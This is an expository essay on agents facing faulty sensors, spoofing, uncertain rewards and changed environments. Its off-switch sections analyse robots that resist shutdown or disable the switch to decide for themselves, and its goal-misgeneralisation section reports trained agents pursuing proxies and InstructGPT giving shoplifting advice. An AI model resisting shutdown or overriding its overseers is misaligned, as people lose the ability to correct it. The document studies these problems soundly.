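Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse the general case, in which a rare hidden failure affects all the measurements together. In one example, archaeologists test a Roman pot for a trace element in British clay to find out whether it came from Britain or Italy. The test is wrong 30% of the time. However, 1% of pots come from makers who added the element themselves, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever the clay came from. The probability of British origin peaks at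 about 95% after five positive results and falls to about 62% after twenty. In another example, if one police line-up in 10,000 is strongly biased against the suspect, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

These results depend on the assumption that a failure makes every further measurement worthless. If the test still distinguished the two clays slightly in contaminated pots, enough results would raise confidence again. The agent must also have given the hidden failure some probability in advance, as with the possibility that the target is in none of the areas.

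### Plausibility gates

Many vehicles reject readings that are too far from what they predicted. They usually estimate their position with a Kalman filter, which gives a best estimate and a margin of uncertainty. Haydon and Brashar's *A Monitor for Correlated Kalman Filter Innovations* sets out the tests that these filters use. The innovation is the difference between a reading and its predicted value, y = z − Hx, where z is the reading, x is the estimated state and H converts that state into the expected reading. Its expected variance is S = HPHᵀ + R, where P describes the uncertainty of the estimate and R the noise of the sensor.

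For example, the flask robot predicts that a wall is 10 metres away, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and its rangefinder has a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. The innovation should then have a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 metres. A reading of 10.6 metres is 1.2 standard deviations from the prediction, and a reading of 12 metres is 4. If the designers set the gate at 3, the robot uses the first reading and rejects the second. This gate would reject only about three good readings in a thousand if the model were correct. ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, part of the documentation for a widely used drone autopilot, expresses the result as a ratio, and the filter rejects a reading if the ratio is above 1.

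When the robot accepts the reading of 10.6 metres, it moves its estimate about a third of the way towards it, to 10.2 metres, and cuts its standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.24 metres. This cut depends on the assumed noise and not on the reading, so a stream of echoes reduces the standard deviation as much as a stream of independent measurements would. If the rangefinder always reads 0.6 metres too far and the robot has no other way to measure the distance, its estimate drifts to the wrong value. The false readings then match the prediction and easily pass the gate.

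Haydon and Brashar describe a second standard test, which adds up squared innovations over a period to catch small persistent errors that a single-reading gate misses. In 100,000 simulated trials, they added errors to pairs of readings, with a correlation of 0.5 so that the two errors tended to go in the same direction. Both standard tests raised an alarm less than 2% of the time, while a monitor they designed to detect such correlations raised one 99% of the time. But the monitor subtracts the average error before making its comparison, so it would miss a constant offset. The simulated errors also came from a much simpler process than a real sensor's.

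A gate also rejects correct readings when the world has changed. If the rangefinder reads 12 metres when the agent expected 10, the sensor may be broken, or someone may have taken down a partition. The innovation is 2 metres in both cases, so a test on the innovation can't distinguish them.

Designers have to choose whether to risk accepting false readings or rejecting correct ones. The documentation for PX4, another drone autopilot, describes two modes for satellite navigation. In automatic mode, the software treats the satellite position as generally reliable. If an operator switches satellite navigation on in mid-flight while the signals are false, the drone resets its estimate to the false position, which the documentation calls "potentially dangerous". In dead-reckoning mode, where the drone relies more on its other sensors, the software rejects a satellite position that is very different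 from its own estimate, but if that estimate has drifted too far, it labels correct satellite data as faulty.

Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, recount how their NASA team handled surprising satellite readings of ozone over Antarctica. The software used model ozone profiles covering 200 to 650 Dobson units, a measure of the total ozone overhead, and flagged anything far outside that range. In June 1984 it flagged many Antarctic readings from the previous September and October. The team first suspected the satellite, which was well past its design life, but soon ruled out a fault. They then checked the usually trusted South Pole ground station, which had reported normal values, about twice as high as the satellite's.

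The ground station was wrong, presumably because of an operator's error, and the team had to wait until October 1984 for new data that confirmed the satellite readings. Bhartia and McPeters write that the team found the anomaly within hours of processing the data and submitted a summary for a conference in December 1984. This contradicts a popular story that NASA noticed the low values only after British researchers published their own discovery of the ozone loss in May 1985. If the team's own account is right, the gate did no lasting harm, because it flagged the strange readings for people to investigate. A robot that simply discards flagged readings cannot investigate them later.

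### Voting among sensors

Designers can fit several sensors so that the good ones outvote a faulty one. If three sensors are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. In the tiger problem, opening the door that the majority indicates is safe would then have an expected value of +3.3. If all three sensors always make the same errors, the majority is right only 85% of the time and the expected value is −6.5, the same as with one sensor. The searchers for Air France 447 faced a similar problem because one crash could silence both of its beacons.

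By default, PX4 runs a single filter and switches to another sensor if one stops sending data, but this does not protect against a sensor that keeps sending plausible wrong data. Operators can instead run several filters at once, each with a different pairing of motion sensor and compass, and PX4 selects the one whose data are most consistent. With three or more motion sensors, it can use the median to isolate a faulty one more quickly. These methods work well when one sensor sticks or jumps, but two compasses near the same steel beam may agree closely on the wrong heading, and a consistency test would favour them.

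The same problem arises among language-model agents, which act through tools over many steps. In an experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), several agents read a shared feed. They accepted a rumour more than half the time, both when they decided by majority vote and when a judge who could see the original material reviewed the matter. The paper recommends recording which evidence supports each conclusion and which connections an agent added, so that later agents can tell independent support from repetition. A robot with several sensors could use a similar record, but only if its designers know which sensors can fail together.

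### Detectors of unfamiliar input

For camera images, designers often add an out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data. According to *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), simple statistical detectors for robots are easy to interpret but perform poorly on noisy data and on complex inputs such as images. Detectors based on learned features or on several networks perform better on these but need large, varied datasets, which the designers of a robot trained in one mock-up flat may not have.

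Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the common practice of detecting unfamiliar images with a network trained as a classifier. Some detectors flag an image when the network's classification is uncertain, and others when the network's internal features for the image are far from those it produced in training. But a network trained only to distinguish cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them, because that task doesn't require learning what separates animals from aircraft.

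Li and colleagues tested confidence-based detectors on 14 image networks. Detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Familiar images can cause false alarms too, since a photograph of several objects may lower a network's confidence in any one label. Detectors that measure distance between features can also fail. A small network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks produced such similar features for cats and dogs that its detector recognised dogs as unfamiliar barely better than chance.

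Larger networks and more training data help, but they don't remove the problem. Even with the largest network Li and colleagues tested, some unfamiliar images had features indistinguishable from those of familiar ones. They also trained a network with an extra class for "anything else". In one test, the familiar classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the examples of "anything else" were cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The extra class works only if the designers can anticipate what the unfamiliar inputs will resemble.

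Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar conditions would be of limited use to the flask robot in a new building. Almost every room is unlike the mock-up flat, so the detector would flag nearly all of them, including rooms where the robot could easily find the flask. Li and colleagues argue that designers often want a system to cope with altered conditions rather than flag them, and that the two aims can conflict. When they trained a network to have low confidence on unfamiliar images, it became better at detecting most kinds of new object but lost more than 10% of its accuracy on altered pictures of familiar ones. Some robotics researchers instead train detectors to detect signs that the robot is about to fail, which is closer to what its operators need to know.

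### Deliberate deception

An adversary can create misleading readings on purpose and choose errors that the defences are likely to miss. An adversarial image, for example, is one that somebody has altered, often only slightly, so that a network misclassifies it. The network may be very confident in the wrong answer, and a detector that flags only low-confidence answers will then miss the error. Li and colleagues studied ordinary unfamiliar images rather than adversarial ones, but a detector that misses most of the ordinary ones is a poor defence against images made to defeat it.

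Satellite-navigation receivers face a similar threat called spoofing, in which a transmitter sends counterfeit signals that make the receiver calculate a false position. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) reports that attacks on aircraft are increasing. The signals can look normal. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) describes attackers who rebroadcast genuine signals with a delay. It adds that existing detectors are often expensive and need special antennas or cryptographic authentication.

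Gates and votes offer limited protection against false signals. If the signals are already false when a PX4 drone starts up, the software can't detect this automatically because it has no earlier position to compare them with. The operator has to notice that the map shows the drone in the wrong place. A second receiver on the same drone may not help, because the false signals can reach both.

Drones in a group can compare their positions to detect false satellite signals, but an attacker may be able to shift all the reported positions together and preserve the distances between them. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) tests defences against this attack. With the transmitter 5 kilometres away, an existing countermeasure detected the attack in at most 5% of time windows in any condition tested. A new test, based on small differences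 in how the signals reach each drone, detected it in 14 to 61% of windows while the drones flew straight. When they turned and had precise measurements of the signals' Doppler shift (the change in frequency caused by motion), it detected the attack in every window. The comparison comes from the paper that proposes the new test, and an attacker who knew about the test might adapt to it. Turning also takes time, as listening does for the agent in the tiger problem.

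## Theory: what to do when the objective is uncertain or conditions change

The agent in the tiger problem doesn't know which door is safe, but it knows the reward for each outcome. The flask robot may not know even that, because its designers chose its rewards for a mock-up flat, and these may be wrong for an office building. It may also have learned too little about how buildings work to cope with different floors, doors and people.

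### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat its written reward as evidence about what its designers wanted in the environments they had in mind. In the paper's example, a designer builds a robot that has to reach a target quickly. She expects it to encounter dirt paths and grass, so her reward favours short routes and penalises grass. If the robot later encounters lava and follows the reward literally, it drives straight through because the reward contains no penalty for lava.

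The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. Let w be the weights the designers really place on each feature of a route, such as the number of grass or lava squares. Let φ be the average features of the routes the robot takes in training when it follows the written reward. The probability that designers with true weights w would write that reward is proportional to exp(β w·φ), where β measures how good they are at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w.

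No training route crosses lava, so the lava entry in φ is zero and the true weight on lava has no effect on the result. Seeing the reward therefore doesn't change the robot's belief about lava. Similarly, the flask robot would remain unsure whether its designers valued flasks or white trays, since both rewards lead to the same behaviour in the mock-up flat.

A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava may still cross it. Suppose the robot believes a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward treats lava as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead make the robot sample reward weights from its belief and plan for the worst case among them. If a detour loses 3 points and the direct route crosses one square of lava, the direct route is 7 points worse in the worst case, so the robot takes the detour.

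The experiments used simulated maps, with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. The cautious robot avoided lava reliably when it had a separate feature for each type of terrain. In another test, two sensors had always agreed in training, but some new squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A robot that took its reward literally could head for these squares, while the cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

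In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. It still avoided most lava if its reward depended directly on the measurements. Both the literal and cautious robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target.

This method makes the robot too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it also avoids unfamiliar things that might be good, "like a giant pot of gold". An office building has lifts, glass doors and polished floors that the mock-up flat lacked, and a robot that assumes the worst about all of them may not move beyond the lobby.

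How cautious the robot is depends partly on what it compares its plans with. If it compares them with staying at the starting point, it tends not to move when it is very uncertain. In the simulations, comparing them with typical training behaviour worked best, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. They expect the robot will need to ask its designer follow-up questions rather than rely on caution alone.

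The robot also needs to know which environment the designers had in mind, and its list of possible rewards has to include something close to the true one. If the robot describes terrain only by its colour, for example, there may be no set of weights that captures what Alice wants. The method also assumes that designers make independent errors, so a systematic error in how they write rewards could lead the robot to infer the wrong one.

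### The off-switch game

An uncertain robot can let a person decide instead of assuming the worst. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that wants to maximise a human's payoff but doesn't know whether its planned action is good for her. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, she can let it continue or switch it off.

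Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A faultless human allows the action only when it is good, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The difference of 4 is the average loss she prevents. Waiting is valuable because her choice gives the agent information about the payoff, as listening does in the tiger problem.

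If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, she allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4.

Suppose a robot can either act immediately or wait for a human to allow or block the action. A good action is worth 10, a bad one −10, and no action 0. If the action is good with probability p and the human judges it wrongly with probability e, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e. When p is at least one half, the robot should wait only if the human is wrong less often than the robot's own best guess.

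| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Error rate below which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | none |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome always does better by waiting for a perfectly rational human to approve or stop its action. A robot that is certain of the payoff gains nothing by waiting, and loses on average if the human might make a mistake. Not waiting can be reasonable, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the robot makes the same calculation when its certainty is misplaced.

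In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't solve this by making it as uncertain as possible. Additional uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. The game also assumes that asking the human does not itself reduce the payoff. In the example with p = 0.6, if the delay reduced the payoff by more than 4 points, it would be better to act at once, even if the human were faultless.

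### Objections to relying on deference

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that these results require the robot to have a correct model of what the human might want. In his example, a risky action is worth either +2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. With probability 0.1, the robot's program contains a sign error that makes it read the −50 as +54. A robot with this error expects at least 2 points from the risky action, so it takes that action whatever the human advises.

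The error causes a loss of 50 points in 5% of games, which averages 2.5 points per game. The other games add at most 1.45 points to the average, so the human loses overall. An off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help, because no advice can lower the faulty robot's estimate of the risky action's value below 2. As with the echo in the tiger problem, the robot calculates correctly from a wrong model.

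If the robot is hard-wired to obey the switch, the human can gain 0.9 points on average by requesting the safe action and switching the robot off if it does anything else. But if the robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works, a faulty robot will do so. Carey considers rewarding the robot for being switched off. Too large a reward makes a working robot shut down as well, and a reward that exactly replaces what the robot would lose fails if bypassing the switch brings even a small benefit. He recommends building a small shutdown module that designers can verify separately and giving the rest of the system a slight incentive to keep it.

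In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) is more sceptical about the extent of such problems. He argues that a robot may have several goals, including respect for human preferences, so the fact that staying switched on would help it achieve one goal doesn't show that it will resist shutdown. He also argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem reduce performance considerably.

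Another objection is that a robot may stop deferring once it can learn about the objective in other ways. If the human in the earlier example errs 10% of the time, waiting for her is worth 5. If the robot can instead disable the switch, watch her until it knows whether the action is good, and then decide for itself, it gets 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that the robot in their game can learn about the objective only from the human's use of the switch.

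Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops the objection, arguing that a robot that expects to learn more later already has a reason to avoid being switched off now. Designers can't prevent this by hiding the objective from the robot. Deferring makes sense only if the human's behaviour depends on the objective, and the robot can learn about the objective from any such behaviour.

Defenders of the approach reply that a robot that has learned what people want can stop deferring to them without harm. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a result by Milli and colleagues in which a robot that infers an imperfect human's preferences can outperform one that follows her orders literally. On this view, the danger comes from learning the wrong objective, as Carey's faulty robot might.

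Arbital accepts that designers could rely on such learning if they could specify starting beliefs that lead to the right objective, but argues that nobody knows how. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. So the disagreement is largely about whether the objectives the robot considers possible include the right one, which inverse reward design also requires.

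Even a faultless human may lack information that the robot has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has obtained some code to delete files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

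| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human has to decide without knowing which code it has. She should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1 points, and agree on version 2.0, where it averages +2. This gives 1 point on average. The assistant does better by running old code without asking and asking only about new code, which gives an average of (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75 points.

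Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if it can tell the human everything it has observed. But giving the human only some more information, or allowing only limited communication, can make it optimal for the assistant to defer less often.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an agent might not value learning, or might not learn people's actual preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result applies only to an agent that is already trying to serve the human's interests. If training gave the flask robot the target of reaching white trays, it has no reason to treat a person's attempt to switch it off as information about what to do with the flasks.

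### Mapping a building before anyone names the target

Sometimes the robot arrives before anyone has decided what it should fetch. It could explore in the meantime, so that it can plan well for whatever target it is later given. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) shows how much exploration this takes.

In their model, the environment has S states, the agent has A actions to choose from, and each episode lasts H steps. The agent explores for a number of episodes without any reward. Somebody then gives it a reward function, and it must find a policy within ε of the best possible score without any further exploration. The algorithm has four stages:

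1. For each state and step, the agent pretends that reaching that state at that step earns a reward, and learns policies that reach it as often as possible.
2. It runs these policies in random order and records what happens.
3. It uses the records to estimate the probability of each next state after each action.
4. When a reward function arrives, it plans with these estimates.

The agent can ignore states that it is very unlikely to reach under any policy. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so these states have little effect on the average score.

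With high probability, one period of exploration is enough for any number of later reward functions, even if someone chooses them after seeing how the agent did on earlier ones. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term in the number of episodes is H⁵S²A/ε². Jin and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs at least about H²S²A/ε² episodes. A reward known in advance requires about H²SA/ε², so not knowing the target multiplies the necessary exploration by about S. In a building with 100 distinguishable positions, that is a factor of 100, and doubling the number of positions quadruples the total.

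The additional factor arises because the agent must learn the probability of every possible next state, while an agent with a known reward only needs to learn how good the next state is on average. Later algorithms reduced the dependence on H. One of them matches the lower bound, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Reward-Free Exploration with General Function Approximation* (2024).

Even a rough idea of the possible targets saves a lot of exploration. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a variant in which the agent must plan for N possible reward functions. The number of episodes then grows with S × log N instead of S². For 1,000 possible targets, log N (the natural logarithm) is about 7, while S is 100 in the example building. The two formulas have different powers of H, so this comparison shows only how the number of episodes grows.

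These guarantees assume that the agent always knows which state it is in, that the rules of the environment stay the same, and that the agent can start again after each episode. They also assume that exploration is harmless. An agent that follows this method would try to visit the lava to learn what happens there, while the cautious agent from inverse reward design would stay away. A robot in a real building needs a way to decide which unfamiliar places it can safely explore.

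### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

An agent that enters a new building usually can't explore all of it before acting, so it has to rely on what it learned elsewhere. People sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorems as proof that no general method for this can exist. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one for search and optimisation in 1997.

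Suppose ten offices each contain one flask, either beside the sink or somewhere else, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements. A robot visits nine offices and finds every flask beside the sink. Only two arrangements fit what it has seen, one with the tenth flask beside the sink and one with it elsewhere. If all 1,024 arrangements were equally likely at the start, these two are still equally likely, so the robot has no reason to predict one over the other. A robot that expected the opposite of everything it had seen would do equally well on average.

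According to the general theorem for learning, every learning method has the same accuracy on inputs it hasn't seen, averaged equally over all possible rules connecting inputs to outputs. According to the theorem for search, any two methods that never check a place twice perform equally well, averaged over all possible ways of assigning values to places.

Experience can therefore help an agent in new places only if the agent assumes that some environments are more likely than others. Some methods can still work better than others in real buildings, because real buildings are not a uniform sample of all conceivable arrangements. People keep flasks near sinks for reasons that also apply in the tenth office. A method that works better in ordinary buildings must do worse in other imaginable ones, but most of those have no pattern, and the robot may never encounter one. Similarly, the search rule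 p × d beats a random order only because the starting probabilities or detection probabilities differ between places.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) conclude in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that stays competent when conditions change must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. This model represents which parts of the environment influence which others, so the agent can use it to predict what will happen if someone changes one of them.

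In the mock-up flat, for instance, the kitchen light might be on whenever the flask is in the kitchen, because the flask's owner brings it there and turns on the light. A robot can do well there by following the light. In the office, a cleaner turns on all the lights. To keep choosing well, the robot has to treat a light differently when it knows that the cleaner turned it on, because the light in the flat was on because the owner was there, and a light doesn't affect where the flask is.

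Richens and Everitt assume that the agent knows what has changed and makes nearly the best possible decision under a large set of changes, including random mixtures of them. The best decision must also depend on the conditions, since otherwise the agent could always do the same thing. Finally, the decision must not alter anything else that the payoff depends on. A robot meets this condition if it only guesses where a flask is, but may not if it moves furniture to reach the flask. Under these assumptions, for almost all environments, an observer who knows the agent's payoffs can reconstruct an approximate causal model from its decisions. The model is exact if the decisions are perfect. If they fall slightly short of the best possible, the model's error grows at most in proportion to the shortfall.

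The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches its decision. Suppose the robot scores a point for correctly guessing whether the flask is in the left or the right room, and it normally guesses the room on the right. The observer tells it that somebody has moved the flask to the left room with probability q, and otherwise has changed nothing. As q increases from 0, the robot switches its guess to the left room at q = 0.2. The two rooms are equally likely at that point, so if x is the original probability that the flask is on the left, then 0.2 + 0.8x = 0.5, and x is 0.375.

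The observer can repeat this with the light held on or off. If the switching point stays the same, turning on the light has no effect on where the flask is. With enough such tests, the observer can work out which variables influence which others, and how strongly.

The condition that the agent doesn't influence anything else that matters seriously restricts the result, since most robots act to change their surroundings. A follow-up paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, extends the result to agents that do influence their surroundings.

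### What an agent with many goals must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for an agent that pursues many goals in a single environment. An observer who sets the agent's goals can use its choices alone to estimate the probability of each next state after each action. The result assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent can see the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. It also assumes that, for every goal made up of at most n successive parts, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

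For example, suppose an observer wants to know how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. The robot must first turn left or right, then push the door 100 times. If it turned left, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it turned right, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A competent robot turns in the direction that makes success more likely. The observer repeats the test with larger values of k. If the robot switches from right to left when k reaches 70, the door opens on about 70% of pushes.

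Longer goals give more accurate estimates, and the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. An agent that is competent only at one-step goals may not contain enough information for a useful estimate. The original proof also requires the agent to see its whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes this condition.

In these theorems, the observer already knows the agent's goal and only has to work out its world model. The theorems are therefore consistent with the earlier point that nobody can recover both from behaviour alone.

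One criticism is that the theorems show only that the agent's policy contains certain information. The observer assembles the model from many of the agent's separate choices, and the agent may have no internal component that simulates the environment. Whether this counts as having a world model depends on the definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for learned simulators, video generators and several other kinds of system, and some agents write their world models as computer programs.

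The assumptions are also demanding. The world-model theorem's condition applies to every goal, so the theorem as stated gives no guarantee for an agent that does well on most goals but fails completely on a few, as real agents often do. The theorems don't show how an agent could acquire the necessary model or how much experience it would need.

Neither theorem covers the flask robot's whole problem. The 2025 theorem covers only one environment, so the robot could have an excellent world model of the mock-up flat, reach every goal there, and still get lost in the office. The 2024 theorem covers changes between environments, but only for an agent that knows what has changed, and the robot would have to discover that itself.

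## Experiments: trained agents whose target is moved

The theorems above assume a known target. Experimenters have also studied agents that cope well with a new environment but whose target is uncertain. The experimenters train an agent with its target in one place, then move the target and watch where the agent goes.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. Software generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one sequence of moves. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels and learned to reach the end competently. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random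 places.

The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end. It often collected the coin anyway, because the coin lay in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* on 50,000 test levels, and their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever while the coin lay in view behind it.

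Langosco and colleagues also placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels made the agent go for the coin much more often in the test, and larger shares raised the rate further.

### A formal test

Langosco and colleagues also put their definition of goal misgeneralisation into numbers. They calculate the probability of the agent's path, τ, first for an agent that pursues some reward function R and then for a "device", a policy d that nobody has optimised for any goal:

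- p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over the possible reward functions
- p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over the possible devices

Here η is the weight the observer gives each possibility in advance. Besides low reward, the definition requires p_agent to be greater than p_device on average over the policy's paths.

Langosco and colleagues tried this on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading straight to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent, the same as for paths to its new position. The probability was only 0.07 for paths that imitated an agent that has memorised one route, starts somewhere else and moves at random.

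The test works in this small grid because an observer can list every possible goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that in large environments the sums become too hard to compute and sensible prior weights are hard to choose. They therefore base their conclusions about CoinRun on the agent's observed behavior rather than on this calculation.

### Mazes, keys and chests

In a second game, the agent is a mouse that must find cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training, and the mouse still went to that corner when they later put the cheese elsewhere. They then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner. The mouse learned to look for cheese more reliably as the region grew, but it continued to use location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

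Colour can also be a proxy. In another version of the maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place. In the test, it could go to a red line or a yellow gem, and it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is goal misgeneralisation if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow things, and the training reward fits both.

In the third game, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only chests earn reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it was worth collecting every key. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was holding.

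### Examples outside these games

Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape and has to visit coloured spheres in an order it isn't given. It gains points for each correct sphere and loses them for each wrong one. In training, a partner program sometimes visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it.

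Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it and did far worse than an agent that moved at random, even though it could observe the points it was losing. In a separate test, they turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a capability failure.

An agent can also cause the distribution shift itself. In another game, Shah and colleagues had agents collect apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. They trained one agent on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step games. The agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step games had experienced the period without monsters and did not make this mistake.

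One example used a large language model without reward training. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it asked a user for the values of two unknowns and then calculated an expression. Gopher generalised correctly to expressions with one or three unknowns. But when the expression was 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6 before it answered. All ten examples were consistent with always asking at least one question.

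Shah and colleagues are less sure about InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Its training included few harmful questions, so it may have learned to give informative answers even to harmful questions. However, its raters were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded advice like this. If they did, the model learned the behavior it was rewarded for, and the fault was in the reward.

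Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the effect, and they note that such examples provide little evidence of how often it occurs in practice.

### Why more of the same training does not help

CoinRun's training levels are ambiguous in the same way as the flask robot's mock-up flat. An agent gets the same 10 points whether it heads for the coin or for the right-hand end, and adding more levels of the same kind would not change this. In a level with the coin halfway along and off the direct path, only the policy that heads for the coin gets the 10 points.

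Anyone who tries to infer the target from the agent's moves has the same difficulty, the partial identifiability described earlier. Langosco and colleagues use a distinction that Amin and Singh drew in 2016. Some reward functions lead to the same behaviour everywhere, so no level can show whether an agent values the coin at 10 points or 20. Others lead to the same behaviour only in the situations seen so far, so a new level can distinguish them.

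Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to seek the coin or merely head right. Suppose also that in levels with a moved coin, a coin-seeker collects it 95% of the time and an agent that heads right does so 55% of the time, about the rate of the simple program. If the agent misses the coin once, the probability that it merely heads right rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If it collects the coin, the probability that it seeks the coin rises only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.55), or 63%, because an agent that heads right would often collect it too.

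Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) argue in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* that an observer has to allow for how hard each goal is to reach. They prove that one existing imitation method ignores this difficulty and can be systematically wrong about what the demonstrator was doing.

### How many levels it takes

A single level with a moved coin can distinguish a policy of going to the coin from one of always heading right, but it may not change what the agent learns. If one level in 100,000 has a moved coin, always heading right lowers the average score by at most 0.0001 points out of 10. Training rarely finds the exact best policy, and it may stop long before such a small difference matters.

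Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and training guarantees only that a policy's average score is within ε of the best possible. If the proxy and the target require different behaviour in a share α of training levels, and α is no greater than ε, then a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly can meet that guarantee. The theorem shows only that training could produce such a policy.

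They then measured the threshold in three simple grid games. With standard training on randomly drawn levels, about 10% of the levels had to place the cheese away from the corner before the mouse reliably learned to seek the cheese. A game with keys and chests also needed about 10%. In the third game, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

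### Which target the agent tends to learn

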